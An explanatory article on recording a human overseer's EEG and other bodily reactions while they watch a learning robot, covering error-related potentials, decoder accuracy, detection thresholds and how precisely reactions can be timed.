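# Brain and body signals as records of an overseer's reactions to a learning agent

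## What is an implicit reaction record, and which body signals can supply one?

An implicit reaction record is a time-stamped log of a person's bodily reactions as they watch a robot or other learning agent work. Researchers collect these reactions mainly with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up small voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and sometimes with skin sensors or a camera pointed at the face. They hope an agent could learn from these reactions much as it learns from a correction, without the watcher having to speak or press anything. The idea draws on robotics, where people already supervise machines and correct them by hand, and on neuroscience, where researchers have known since the early 1990s that the brain responds to errors with a recognisable electrical pattern.

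The overseer is the person who watches the agent, and an intervention is any overt act by which the overseer stops or corrects the agent. For example, an overseer is watching a robot move cartons through a warehouse when a colleague tells her by radio that aisle 6 has closed. The robot has no radio and its map still shows the aisle as open, so the closure is a hidden cue, meaning information that the overseer acts on and the agent cannot observe. The robot then turns towards aisle 6. The overseer notices, waits in case it is only passing, and presses the stop button when it reaches the entrance, four seconds after the turn.

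### What an intervention log holds

The robot's software stores the time of the button press, the robot's position and the overseer's next command. A family of training methods uses logs like this. In human-gated imitation learning, the agent acts on its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), a human expert takes over when something goes wrong, and the agent then trains on the expert's actions.

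The trouble is that the entries tend to come late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give several reasons: experts get distracted, small errors become visible only once they have added up, and as the agent improves people start to trust it to recover by itself. They model the expert as someone who keeps a running total of how bad the agent's recent behaviour has been. An intervention comes at time $t$ when

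$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

where $c^*$ is the cost that the expert privately attaches to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, $w$ is the number of past steps the expert takes into account, and $\alpha$ is the expert's tolerance. An attentive expert has a low $\alpha$ and steps in early. A distracted one has a high $\alpha$ and steps in late or not at all.

An ordinary log contains no value for $\alpha$, so Zhu and colleagues ask the expert for it afterwards. Without it, the longer the expert delays, the more actions could have provoked the takeover and the harder it is to identify the one that did. If an expert grabs the controls just before a drifting robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In the study's simulations, agents trained on delayed interventions did worse overall than those trained on prompt ones. Human experts also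 sometimes reacted too late without being told to wait, and a few took over when they could no longer prevent the crash.

How long people wait before intervening also depends on their experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot that explored four tunnel maps with failures built in. Everyone saw the same pre-recorded runs, and each run ended when the participant placed a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head for. Novices intervened earliest. Intermediate and experienced users waited until closer to the failure, apparently because they knew the robot well enough to give it time to recover. Only five participants counted as experienced, so I would not rely on the size of that gap. The system recorded the time and location of each waypoint, but the experimenters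 had to ask participants after each run why they had intervened.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of people's corrections to a robot depended on the path it had taken as well as what it was doing at that moment, so even an exact time stamp does not point to a single action.

Some reactions never become interventions. Suppose the robot turns towards aisle 6, which alarms the overseer, but a second later its planner picks another route. The overseer does nothing, so the log has no entry. This gap can do harm because some methods treat the lack of an intervention as endorsement, and would count the turn as approved. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) traces this assumption through earlier work.

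### The reaction record and its four tasks

A reaction record would have entries whether or not the overseer acts. Each entry, called a mark, is a detector's output indicating that a reaction happened at a given time.

Driving research gives some reason to think that a bodily signal can precede the overt act. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes how Haufe and colleagues had 18 people in a driving simulator follow a car at 100 km/h and a distance of 20 m. The car sometimes braked hard. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* reports that a system using EEG and the electrical activity of the leg muscles detected the emergency braking 130 ms earlier than one that relied on the pedal. The ten drivers in *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* took 763 ms on average to respond. Those drivers had no reason to hesitate,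 whereas an overseer who waits to see whether a robot recovers may press the button seconds after reacting, so the possible head start is larger. However, a wrong turn in a warehouse is much milder than a near-collision and may well produce a weaker signal.

Reading a reaction involves four tasks. Detecting it means establishing that the overseer reacted at all. Dating it means finding when the reaction began, precisely enough to separate the robot's turn from whatever it did a second earlier. Localizing it means tying the reaction to one action or object in the scene, such as the turn rather than the carton that slipped on the robot's back at about the same time. Explaining it means working out why the overseer reacted, in this case because of the closed aisle.

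A signal can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. A sensor that responds to every alarm after an unpredictable lag detects the alarms but can't show when they occurred. Even a perfectly dated mark has two possible causes if the turn and the slip fell within the same half-second. And a mark firmly tied to the turn contains no information about a radio message.

### The error-related potential

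The error-related potential (ErrP), the EEG response that follows when a person perceives an error, is the most researched signal, at least for people watching machines. In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt showed that people in a fast choice task could correct their own slips without any feedback, as Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) recount in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*. In the early 1990s Falkenstein and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Gehring and colleagues, found an electrical brain response to such errors. They had volunteers respond as fast as they could, then averaged the EEG over many trials, lined up at the moment of the response. Averaging tends to cancel out brain activity unrelated to the error, while activity that follows the error at a fixed delay remains.

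Two features stood out after wrong responses. The first, the error-related negativity, is a dip in voltage that peaks 50 to 100 ms after the response and is strongest over the fronto-central scalp, at the midline electrode FCz, slightly forward of the crown. The second, the error positivity, is a slower rise that peaks at roughly 350 to 500 ms and is strongest further back on the scalp. Both are small, with maximum amplitudes of 15 and 10 microvolts according to Somon and colleagues.

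Correct responses also produce a smaller dip, so researchers who build interfaces usually work with the difference wave, the average trace after errors minus the average trace after correct events. The presence of an ErrP is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a detector has to separate a larger deflection from a smaller one. Somon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which volunteers' muscles sometimes began the wrong response but the volunteers stopped before pressing the button. The early negativity still appeared, but the later positivity did not. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* adds that the negativity is weaker after such partial errors. These findings bear on reactions that nobody acts on, but they concern people's own slips, and an overseer's suppressed alarm at a robot is a different case.

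Experimenters later found related waves in other situations. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, distinguish four kinds of ErrP by how the person perceives the error. The fast choice tasks evoke the response ErrP. Miltner and colleagues found the feedback ErrP in 1997 by asking people to press a button after what felt like one second, then showing them whether they were right. Van Schie and colleagues reported the observation ErrP in 2004 in people watching someone else make mistakes. Ferrez and Millán described the interaction ErrP in 2007, using a cursor that sometimes moved the opposite way when the person pressed a key. The peak times below come from Somon and colleagues for the response and feedback kinds, and from the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* for the other two.

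| Kind | What the person perceives | Reported peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Their own slip, as they make it | Negative at 50–100 ms after the response, positive at 350–500 ms |
| Feedback | A signal that their earlier choice was wrong | Negative at 250–300 ms after the signal |
| Interaction | A machine doing something other than what they commanded | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms, broad negative at 450 ms |
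| Observation | An error by another person or a machine they do not control | Watching a person: negative at about 250 ms. Watching a cursor: positive at 200 ms, negative at 260 ms, positive at 330 ms. Watching a robot: positive at 300 ms, negative at 400 ms |

The warehouse overseer gave the robot no command and only watches it, so she produces the observation kind. If she had typed in a destination and the robot had gone somewhere else, her reaction would better fit the interaction kind. An overseer who alternates between watching and giving commands will probably produce both kinds in one shift.

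The observation ErrP, in the last row of the table, does not have one shape. The review could not give a definitive list of the components to expect from each kind of ErrP, because studies with similar tasks reported different peaks at different times. The signal is steadier within a given person and task. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, report that classifiers kept their performance several months after calibration.

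People also tend to produce smaller error-related potentials (ErrPs) when they monitor a device than when they control it, according to Chavarriaga and colleagues. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes one experiment in which a heavy mental workload reduced ErrP amplitude and another in which boredom did. Boredom is likely when someone supervises a mostly competent robot for eight hours.

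On the other hand, the ErrP depends on the person's own idea of what is correct, which makes it interesting when there is a hidden cue. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), seven volunteers directed a robot arm with hand gestures they chose themselves. No instructions appeared on a screen, so only the volunteer knew which way the arm should move. The arm's wrong movements still evoked ErrPs. By the same logic, the turn towards aisle 6 should evoke one in the overseer who heard the radio message but not in a colleague who missed it.

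### Skin, heart, eyes, blood and face

Achanccaray and colleagues list sweat, heart and eye measures among the signals that a robot could use to estimate a person's state, but the studies they review all rely on EEG. These other measures are in some ways easier to collect than EEG, but in most ways less specific.

Alarm activates the sweat glands of the palms and fingers, and sweat conducts electricity. Two electrodes on the fingers can therefore detect a skin conductance response, a brief rise in how well the skin conducts. Any kind of arousal can cause one, including the startle from a slamming door.

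Chest electrodes or an optical sensor in a wristband can measure pulse. The interval between heartbeats changes when a person is startled or under strain, but also when they stand up.

Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, and an eye-tracking camera can measure their width. They also respond strongly to light, so they are difficult to use as a signal in a warehouse with bright loading doors. The same camera shows where the overseer is looking, which could help identify what they reacted to.

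Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much returns, which depends on how much oxygen the blood in the outer brain carries. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, so fNIRS measures neural activity indirectly and with a delay.

Recording facial movement takes only a video camera. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) contains recordings of people's faces as they watched videos of failures, and tries labelling the frames both by when a face showed a reaction and by when the failure happened. The two sets of labels differ whenever someone reacts before or after the failure. Facial expressions can also mislead about what kind of event occurred. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) shows similar expressions when a robot leaves a bin after correctly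 placing a pipe in it and when it shoves the same bin with the pipe.

### From a voltage trace to a mark

Turning EEG into marks requires a decoder, a trained classifier that converts a stretch of signal into a probability of a reaction. Kim and colleagues used a fairly typical procedure. They recorded from 64 electrodes and cut out an epoch, a short stretch of signal around an event, from 0.1 s before the robot arm began to move until 1 s after. They kept only the slow waves between 0.5 and 10 Hz, at 50 samples a second, and combined the 64 channels into 8 that made the response clearer. A 0.7 s window yields 35 samples on each of the 8 channels, or 280 numbers. They used these numbers to train a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two groups of points, to tell error epochs from correct ones.

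This is event-locked detection, in which the software already has the time when the arm started to move and examines the signal from there. In the warehouse, the software has no marker identifying the turn as the event to examine, so the decoder would have to scan the continuous signal, which is asynchronous detection. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, identify dependence on a known trigger as a drawback of most ErrP classifiers.

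Because errors are usually rarer than correct actions, plain accuracy is a poor measure of a decoder. Each of Kim and colleagues' training sets contained 10 erroneous and 80 correct movements. Imagine a decoder that gives these results on such a set:

| | Mark | No mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous movement | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct movement | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of real errors that produce a mark, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of error-free stretches that produce a mark, here 8 of 80, or 10%, so the true negative rate is 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, here 85%. Plain accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct, here 80 of 90, or about 89%. A decoder that never produced a mark would have the same plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is chance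 level.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of the marks are false. In the table, half of the 16 marks are false, and a reader of the record couldn't tell which ones. That share rises as errors become rarer, even if both rates stay the same. The true positive rate also depends on the overseer's attention as well as the decoder, because an error produces no ErrP if the overseer was looking elsewhere.

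### Passive interfaces

A brain-computer interface decodes brain activity into input for a machine. Most early ones asked the user to control something on purpose, such as moving a cursor by imagining a hand movement. Researchers introduced error-related potentials (ErrPs) to catch the interface's mistakes. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* lists the first systems to use them as one by Parra and colleagues in 2003, which corrected people's wrong responses, and one by Ferrez and Millán in 2008, which stopped a cursor. The step that matters for a learning agent came in 2007, when Chavarriaga and colleagues used the ErrPs of people watching a cursor to make its wrong moves less likely in future, though only in offline analysis.

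Zander and Kothe later called this style of interface passive, because it relies on brain activity that arises while the user does something else. An active interface relies on activity the user produces deliberately, and a reactive one on the response to a stimulus the system presents. The idea is older than the term. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* credits Pope and colleagues with the first brain-based system for adaptive automation, which divided a tracking task between person and machine according to an EEG index of engagement.

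Robot learning researchers have since taken up the passive approach. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses decoded ErrPs in the reward for a seven-joint robot arm that has to reach past obstacles. Earlier work had mostly dealt with navigation and simpler movement. The literature is still small: Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 and ended up with thirteen articles on ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, all from laboratories. In most of them, the experimenters programmed the robot to err in 20 to 35% of trials, a far higher rate than would be acceptable in a warehouse.

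## How often is an error potential read correctly from a single EEG trace?

In laboratory studies, decoders that are given the time of a robot's action correctly classify it as erroneous or not in just over 50% to about 90% of cases. The choice of classifier explains only part of this range. Much of the rest depends on the task, the person being recorded, and how busy or bored that person is.

### Why one trace is hard to read when the average is clear

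The peaks that researchers describe for error-related potentials come from averages over many trials. A reaction record has to be read from a single trial, because the robot turns towards aisle 6 only once. Some other brain-computer interfaces repeat the event. In a P300 speller, for example, rows and columns of letters flash on a screen, and the software looks for the P300, a positive wave that appears about 300 ms after a rare or unexpected stimulus. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* (2010) describes detecting this wave in one trial as very difficult, so spellers normally flash each letter several times. Repeating a robot's mistake would not help in the same way, because it would no longer surprise the overseer.

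Mattes, Porth and colleagues (2023), in *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions*, give figures that allow a rough estimate of how bad the noise is. Their volunteers made mistakes of their own in a choice task, first under instructions to be fast and then under instructions to be accurate. They made about 87 errors each in the fast condition and 27 in the accurate one. The noise left in the averaged trace, measured just before the stimulus, had a standard deviation of 3.56 microvolts in the fast condition and 6.27 in the accurate one. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials $N$, so multiplying by that root recovers the noise in a single trace:

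$$\sigma_{\text{single}} = \sigma_{\text{average}}\sqrt{N}: \qquad 3.56\sqrt{87} \approx 33, \qquad 6.27\sqrt{27} \approx 33$$

The estimated noise in a single trace is about 33 microvolts in both conditions. The error negativity in the averages peaked at 8.4 microvolts below zero in the fast condition and 13.1 in the accurate one, so the noise is roughly two and a half to four times the size of the peak. This calculation uses group means and ignores the few trials that the researchers discarded, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

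Suppose a decoder used just one voltage reading per event, and that reading differed by 10 microvolts on average between errors and correct actions. With normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the true positive and true negative rates would both be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{10}{2 \times 33}\right) = \Phi(0.15) \approx 56\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than guessing. Combining $n$ independent readings multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{n}$, and it takes about 70 of them to reach 90%. That is why decoders work with hundreds of numbers per epoch, such as the 280 that Kim and colleagues used in 2017. Neighbouring samples and electrodes share much of their noise, so 280 numbers amount to far fewer than 280 independent readings.

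The wave also arrives a little earlier or later each time. Mattes and colleagues found that this timing varied about a quarter more when people hurried, which flattened the peak of the average. After they accounted for noise and timing, the difference in peak size between the two conditions was no longer significant. A small average can therefore come from reactions that were quite strong but poorly aligned. Variable timing is a problem for a decoder that expects the wave at a fixed delay. The problem is probably greater for an overseer than for someone pressing a key, since a robot's turn can take a second to become recognisably wrong. Part of the wave may also be missing, as the later positivity doesn't appear after every error, according to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*.

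### From the electrodes to a decision

Decoders handle the noise in stages. *Best practice for single trial detection of event related potentials* lists temporal filtering, spatial filtering and classification as the necessary steps. These steps follow the recording and the removal of signals that don't originate in the brain.

*Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes these early stages in detail. The 24 participants held a robot arm by its handles and steered it towards a target on a screen, as if blasting rust off a surface. In a third of the trials, the arm stopped abruptly at an invisible obstacle. A wireless cap with 32 electrodes recorded 1,000 samples a second. The software logged the robot's events on the same clock as the EEG, because otherwise each epoch would begin at slightly the wrong moment.

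The researchers then reduced the data to 250 samples a second and applied a band-pass filter, which kept only frequencies between 1 and 45 Hz. They removed mains hum and replaced about two faulty channels per person with estimates from neighbouring electrodes. The eyeball carries an electrical charge, so a blink or a glance produces a voltage at the front of the scalp that can be much larger than the ErrP. To remove these voltages, John and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates a recording into sources that vary independently of one another. They deleted every source that an automatic labelling tool rated as less than 30% brain activity, which left an average of only five sources per person.

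Removing eye-movement signals from the EEG is especially important when someone watches a robot. If the robot turns the wrong way, the overseer's eyes follow it, and a decoder trained on uncleaned data could learn to detect that eye movement instead of the error potential. However, John and colleagues cleaned the recording after it was complete, whereas a live system needs filters that are fixed before the data arrives.

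After cleaning, the software cuts out the epochs and applies spatial filtering, which reduced Kim and colleagues' 64 channels to 8. It then converts each epoch into features, the classifier's numerical inputs, such as voltages at successive moments or averages over short windows.

One of the simplest classifiers is linear discriminant analysis. It gives each feature a weight $w$ and adds up the weighted features to produce a score. To choose the weights, it needs the average error epoch, the average correct epoch, and an estimate of how every pair of features varies together. With 280 features, that makes 39,340 variances and covariances. One of Kim and colleagues' training sets contains 90 epochs, which is nowhere near enough to estimate them reliably. Shrinkage is a remedy for this:

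$$w = \tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mu_{\text{error}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}), \qquad \tilde{\Sigma} = (1-\lambda)\hat{\Sigma} + \lambda\nu I$$

Here $\mu_{\text{error}}$ and $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ are the two average epochs, $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix estimated from the data, $\nu$ is the average variance of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to pull the estimate towards the assumption that all features vary equally and independently.

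A support vector machine, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, instead places a straight or curved boundary according to the epochs closest to it. EEGNet, a small convolutional neural network, learns its own filters across time and electrodes, so its designers don't have to choose the features by hand.

*Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces* (Yasemin, 2022), a poster that preceded a full survey with colleagues in 2023, compared several of these options on 11 datasets. It chose methods from studies that had detected ErrPs online with a balanced accuracy of at least 75%. Average scores ran from about 58 to 73, and shrinkage linear discriminant analysis was the most robust classifier. Support vector machines with curved boundaries usually did worse than those with straight ones, perhaps because a flexible boundary overfits a small training set. The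 poster doesn't name the measure behind these scores. If it is balanced accuracy, as the selection rule suggests, then every method averaged below 75% across the 11 datasets, despite having reached that level in its original study.

Yasemin's comparison included no neural networks, so it shows only that shrinkage outperformed other classical methods. In *Detection and Estimation of Cognitive Conflict During Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, a convolutional network performed best of several algorithms at a different task, grading how strongly an unexpected event had jarred people who were moving a robot arm.

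### What the threshold costs

The classifier's score becomes a mark only if it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and produces more false marks. The right setting depends on how often the robot errs, as this calculation for a decoder with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% shows:

| Share of actions that are errors | True marks per 1,000 actions | False marks per 1,000 actions | Share of marks that are false |
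|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 11% | 99 | 89 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

In the last row, which is closest to a working warehouse, almost every mark is wrong. Raising the threshold until only 1% of correct actions produce a mark would help, but with normally distributed noise the true positive rate would fall to about 59%. At one error per 100 actions, that leaves roughly 6 true and 10 false marks in every 1,000 actions. An engineer might accept this for a record to review later, since a person could check 16 moments on video, but the marks would be a poor basis for stopping the robot automatically.

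Calibration is also slow when errors are rare, because a decoder usually needs labelled examples from the person who will wear the cap. Collecting 10 errors takes about 90 actions if a robot errs in 11% of them, and about 1,000 if it errs in 1%. Experimenters therefore have a practical reason to stage mistakes.

### How to read the reported accuracies

Achanccaray and colleagues report average detection accuracies of 54 to 87.2% across the 13 studies they reviewed. These are the ones for which they give a figure:

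| What people watched or did | Electrodes | Classifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed which object a humanoid robot was looking at | 27 | Regularized linear discriminant | about 82% |
| Commanded a robot arm by gesture | 64 | Support vector machine | 87.2% |
| Set a destination for a simulated wheelchair, which sometimes approached obstacles | 8 | Bayesian linear discriminant | 78.6% |
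| Watched a robot arm move along a line towards a target | 16 | Support vector machine | 60% |
| Supervised a robot that chose where to drill | 48 | Neural network | about 54% |

The lowest figure comes from only two participants, so it is weak evidence about the method. The top of the range is also too low, because Kim and colleagues' 2017 paper, one of the 13, reports a balanced accuracy of 91% with a simulated robot and 90% with a real one, in seven people per test.

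The review doesn't specify whether its accuracies are plain or balanced. In most of these studies, errors occur in 20 to 35% of trials, so a decoder that never flagged an error would have a plain accuracy of 65 to 80%. The 60% for the arm moving along a line is worse than that if it is plain accuracy, and a weak but real result if it is balanced accuracy.

A decoder's score also depends on whether the person or the robot's log decides what counts as an error. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which a sensor sometimes misread the person's gesture. If someone gestured left but the sensor recorded right, the robot moved right, and the person saw a mistake while the log showed a correct action. The decoder in this line of work reached 87.2% when scored against the person's view and 86.9% against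 the robot's. The gap is small because misread gestures were uncommon. With a hidden cue, the two views could disagree about the events that matter most. An engineer who scored the decoder against the warehouse robot's log would count a correct mark at the turn towards aisle 6 as a false alarm.

### Differences between people, tasks and caps

A decoder's average performance over seven or twelve people is a poor guide to how well it will work for the next person. Kim and colleagues (2020) call large differences between people a well-known problem in brain-computer interfaces. Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, describe a study by Perrin and colleagues that tested six ways of announcing a simulated robot's next move, from arrows on a screen to spoken words and vibration. The study recorded EEG from only four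 people, and the ranking of the six cues for detection differed completely from person to person.

Accuracy also depends on the task. In Yasemin's comparison, it rose with the dataset's signal-to-noise ratio and with how well the error and correct waves separated. That suggests a team with a poor decoder may gain more by improving the recording or making errors easier to notice than by changing the classifier. Alimardani and Hiraki report an accuracy of 69% for a study in which a robot turned its head the wrong way, compared with about 82% for the same laboratory's game about a robot's gaze.

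A decoder calibrated in one situation can still sometimes work in another. In 2017, Kim and colleagues calibrated theirs while people only watched the robot, which took less time, and then used it while the same people commanded the robot by gesture. The transfer evidently worked, because the 90 and 91% quoted above come from the gesture task. An overseer who alternates between watching and commanding may therefore not need two calibrations, though these were short tasks with three possible movements.

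Button presses are a subtler obstacle to transfer. Researchers often ask people to confirm that they noticed an error by pressing a button. The brain activity that prepares the press overlaps with the ErrP, so a decoder may learn to detect the press instead. Such a decoder would miss reactions that the overseer doesn't act on, which are the ones that make a reaction record interesting. Kim and Kirchner tested for this with an arm brace that occasionally pushed against the wearer's movement. Eight people pressed a button whenever they felt the fault. Decoders transferred well between sessions with and without the press, but less well between sessions with immediate and delayed presses. The first result is reassuring, but the sessions without a press and with a delayed press came from one person each, and Kim and Kirchner call them preliminary.

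A decoder that worked for people it wasn't trained on would remove the need for calibration. The usual test is leave-one-person-out, in which researchers train on everyone in a dataset except one person, test on that person, and repeat for each person. Yasemin lists generalisation across sessions, people and tasks as an objective but leaves the transfer methods meant to achieve it to future work. The 90% figures come from decoders fitted to their own user, so there is no reason to expect the same accuracy for a new overseer without calibration.

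Fitting the EEG cap also takes time. Kim and Kirchner needed one to two hours to fit the EEG and muscle sensors, partly because they kept the resistance between electrode and skin below 5 kilohms. John and colleagues accepted up to 20 kilohms and rechecked it after an hour. Dry electrodes need no gel and would shorten preparation, but they make poorer contact with the skin. Achanccaray and colleagues argue that robots working alongside people call for wireless EEG, but they don't compare dry electrodes with wet ones.

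Fewer electrodes would also help. The accuracies in the table above don't rise steadily with the number of electrodes, and the simulated wheelchair reached 78.6% with eight. Those studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of electrode count, so Yasemin's comparison on shared datasets is more useful. With shrinkage, the features that appear to come from the two electrodes FCz and Cz alone scored 67, against 71 to 73 for a spatial filter. Which electrodes to keep is less obvious than the usual description of the ErrP suggests. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (2026), which used a visual movement task, CP4 and O2, towards the back of the head, contributed to decoding alongside Cz, and a headband with sensors only near the front would have lost that information.

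### When a miss depends on the overseer

Two robot studies suggest that decoders miss errors more often in some circumstances than in others. If so, an engineer can't allow for the misses simply by assuming that a fixed share of real errors, say one in ten, goes undetected.

John and colleagues had participants do mental arithmetic while steering the arm. The problems were easy (such as 9 − 1), medium (13 + 24), or hard (423 − 187). When the arm stopped unexpectedly, both the early negative wave and the later positive wave were smaller when the arithmetic was harder, even though the screen also went black, which made the stop difficult to overlook. Researchers associate the later wave with awareness of the error, and John and colleagues conclude that a heavy workload reduces that awareness.

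Slower movement may also explain part of the effect. People doing hard sums pushed the arm with less force and moved it more slowly, and both waves were smaller when they pushed less. A slow arm stops less abruptly, which may be less surprising. *Detection and Estimation of Cognitive Conflict During Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* supports this possibility, since people showed less conflict when the arm stiffened gradually before an unexpected event than when it stiffened suddenly. An overseer who only watches has no handle to push, so the workload effect might be smaller for her. John and colleagues also measured the size of the waves, not how many errors a decoder would have caught.

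*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* cites several experiments in which the ErrP still appeared while people concentrated on demanding mental tasks. But Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) write in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* that how such conditions affect detection is poorly understood.

John and colleagues also trained EEGNet on the two seconds of EEG before each unexpected stop, and it could predict the size of the waves that followed. If this holds up outside their experiment, software that keeps a reaction record could note, for each stretch without a mark, whether the overseer was in a state to produce a detectable reaction. The lack of a mark while she was doing mental arithmetic would then be weaker evidence that she approved.

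Boredom may have a similar effect. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots* (Fuji and Natsume, 2024), people chose a direction at each junction of a large maze, and the robot went a different way 30% of the time. In the second half of the task, some participants felt bored, the ErrP was smaller, and a neural network recognised it less accurately. However, because the comparison is between early and late trials, tiredness or getting used to the robot going a different way would produce the same pattern.

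The simplest reason for a missing error potential is that the person wasn't paying attention. In 2020, Kim and colleagues asked participants how often they had missed the robot's actions, judged such lapses rare because the task was so simple, and left them out of the analysis. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but over an eight-hour shift lapses could easily become the most common cause of missing error potentials.

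How often the robot errs probably changes the signal as well. John and colleagues limited the unexpected stops to a third of trials so that people wouldn't come to expect them. This was sensible because the ErrP in many interface studies includes a component that resembles the P300, which follows rare or unexpected events. A robot that errs constantly should therefore evoke a weaker response to each error. A nearly perfect one might evoke a stronger response, if the overseer is still watching closely when it errs. Experiments with errors in 11 to 35% of trials can't show whether responses would be stronger or weaker in a warehouse.

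## How precisely can EEG date a reaction when nobody has marked the event?

In laboratory tests, a decoder that scans continuous EEG puts most of its marks within about a second of a sudden, obvious error. That is precise enough to distinguish the robot's turn towards aisle 6 from what it did ten seconds earlier, but often not from what it did one second earlier. The timing is less precise when an error builds up gradually. Errors are also rare in ordinary work, so most marks in an hour of watching would be false alarms.

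### Scanning a continuous signal

An asynchronous decoder runs repeatedly on the most recent stretch of signal. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, reported what they believed was the first live test of this method on ErrPs. Fifteen volunteers sat next to a robot arm and steered its hand towards one of two boxes by sliding their own right hand across a table. In 30% of trials, the software cut their control at a random point on the way and raised the robot's hand by 5 cm. The volunteers kept their eyes on the target box throughout, which limited eye movements in the recording but would hardly be practical for a warehouse overseer.

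The first eight of the twelve blocks supplied training data. For each person, the researchers took the voltages on 61 electrodes from 300 to 750 ms after the robot's hand visibly lifted, which at 500 samples a second is about 13,700 numbers per trial. They reduced these to about 140 with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller set of combinations, and trained a shrinkage linear discriminant on the result. Correct trials had no event to align to, so the researchers used the same interval after an arbitrary point one second into the trial.

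In the last four blocks, the decoder ran live. Every 18 ms it took the latest 450 ms of EEG and calculated the probability that it contained a reaction to an error. The decoder marked a reaction when this probability exceeded a threshold in two windows in a row. The researchers had set the threshold for each person by maximising the product of the true positive and true negative rates in the training data. Neighbouring windows share 432 of their 450 ms, so the rule removes momentary spikes, but the second window adds little independent evidence. If a mark followed an error, the robot's hand came back down and the volunteer regained control.

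The researchers scored whole trials. A correct trial counted as a true negative only if it contained no mark. An error trial counted as a true positive if no mark came before the error and at least one came after it. The true positive rate averaged 70.0% and the true negative rate averaged 86.8%. The other 13.2% of correct trials contained a false mark, though they lasted only about two seconds.

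### When the mark appears

The delay between an error and its mark comes largely from the training interval. The decoder was trained on EEG from 300 to 750 ms after the lift, so the window that best matches its training ends at 750 ms. If that window is the first of the two above the threshold, the mark comes one step later, at 768 ms. The robot adds more delay, since its arm took 210 ms on average to lift visibly after the software's command.

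| Step | Time after the command | Time after the visible lift |
|---|---|---|
| Software cuts the volunteer's control | 0 ms | −210 ms |
| Robot's hand lifts | 210 ms | 0 ms |
| Average positive peak at FCz | 564 ms | 354 ms |
| Best-matching window ends | 960 ms | 750 ms |
| Next window ends, and the mark appears | 978 ms | 768 ms |

A mark can appear sooner if a window that only partly overlaps the training interval already scores above the threshold. It is unlikely to appear before about 320 ms, because the average error and correct traces did not differ significantly until then. A well-aligned mark can therefore realistically appear no earlier than about three quarters of a second after the error becomes visible, or nearly a second after the command.

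This lag matters a great deal for software meant to stop the robot, but less for a record read later, because a constant lag can be subtracted. The robot's 210 ms delay was steady, with a standard deviation of 4 ms. An engineer who compared the marks with the robot's command log without subtracting the delay would place every reaction a fifth of a second too late. The correction would be harder for a warehouse robot whose response time depends on its load and speed.

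Live filtering also delays the signal, because it can use only past samples. In the 2019 experiment, the filter made a negative dip that normally comes before the large positive peak appear after it. Software that processes a recording overnight can avoid this distortion by using samples from both before and after each moment.

These corrections leave open how much the lag varies from one error to the next. Lopes-Dias and colleagues plotted the times of all marks in the error trials for each volunteer, but gave no figure for their spread. Every volunteer had a main cluster within one second of the lift, and some had a second, later cluster. The researchers suggest that these late marks came from a further error reaction, or from the brain's response to the robot starting to move again. The marks are therefore timed in 18 ms steps, but their accuracy is closer to several hundred milliseconds.

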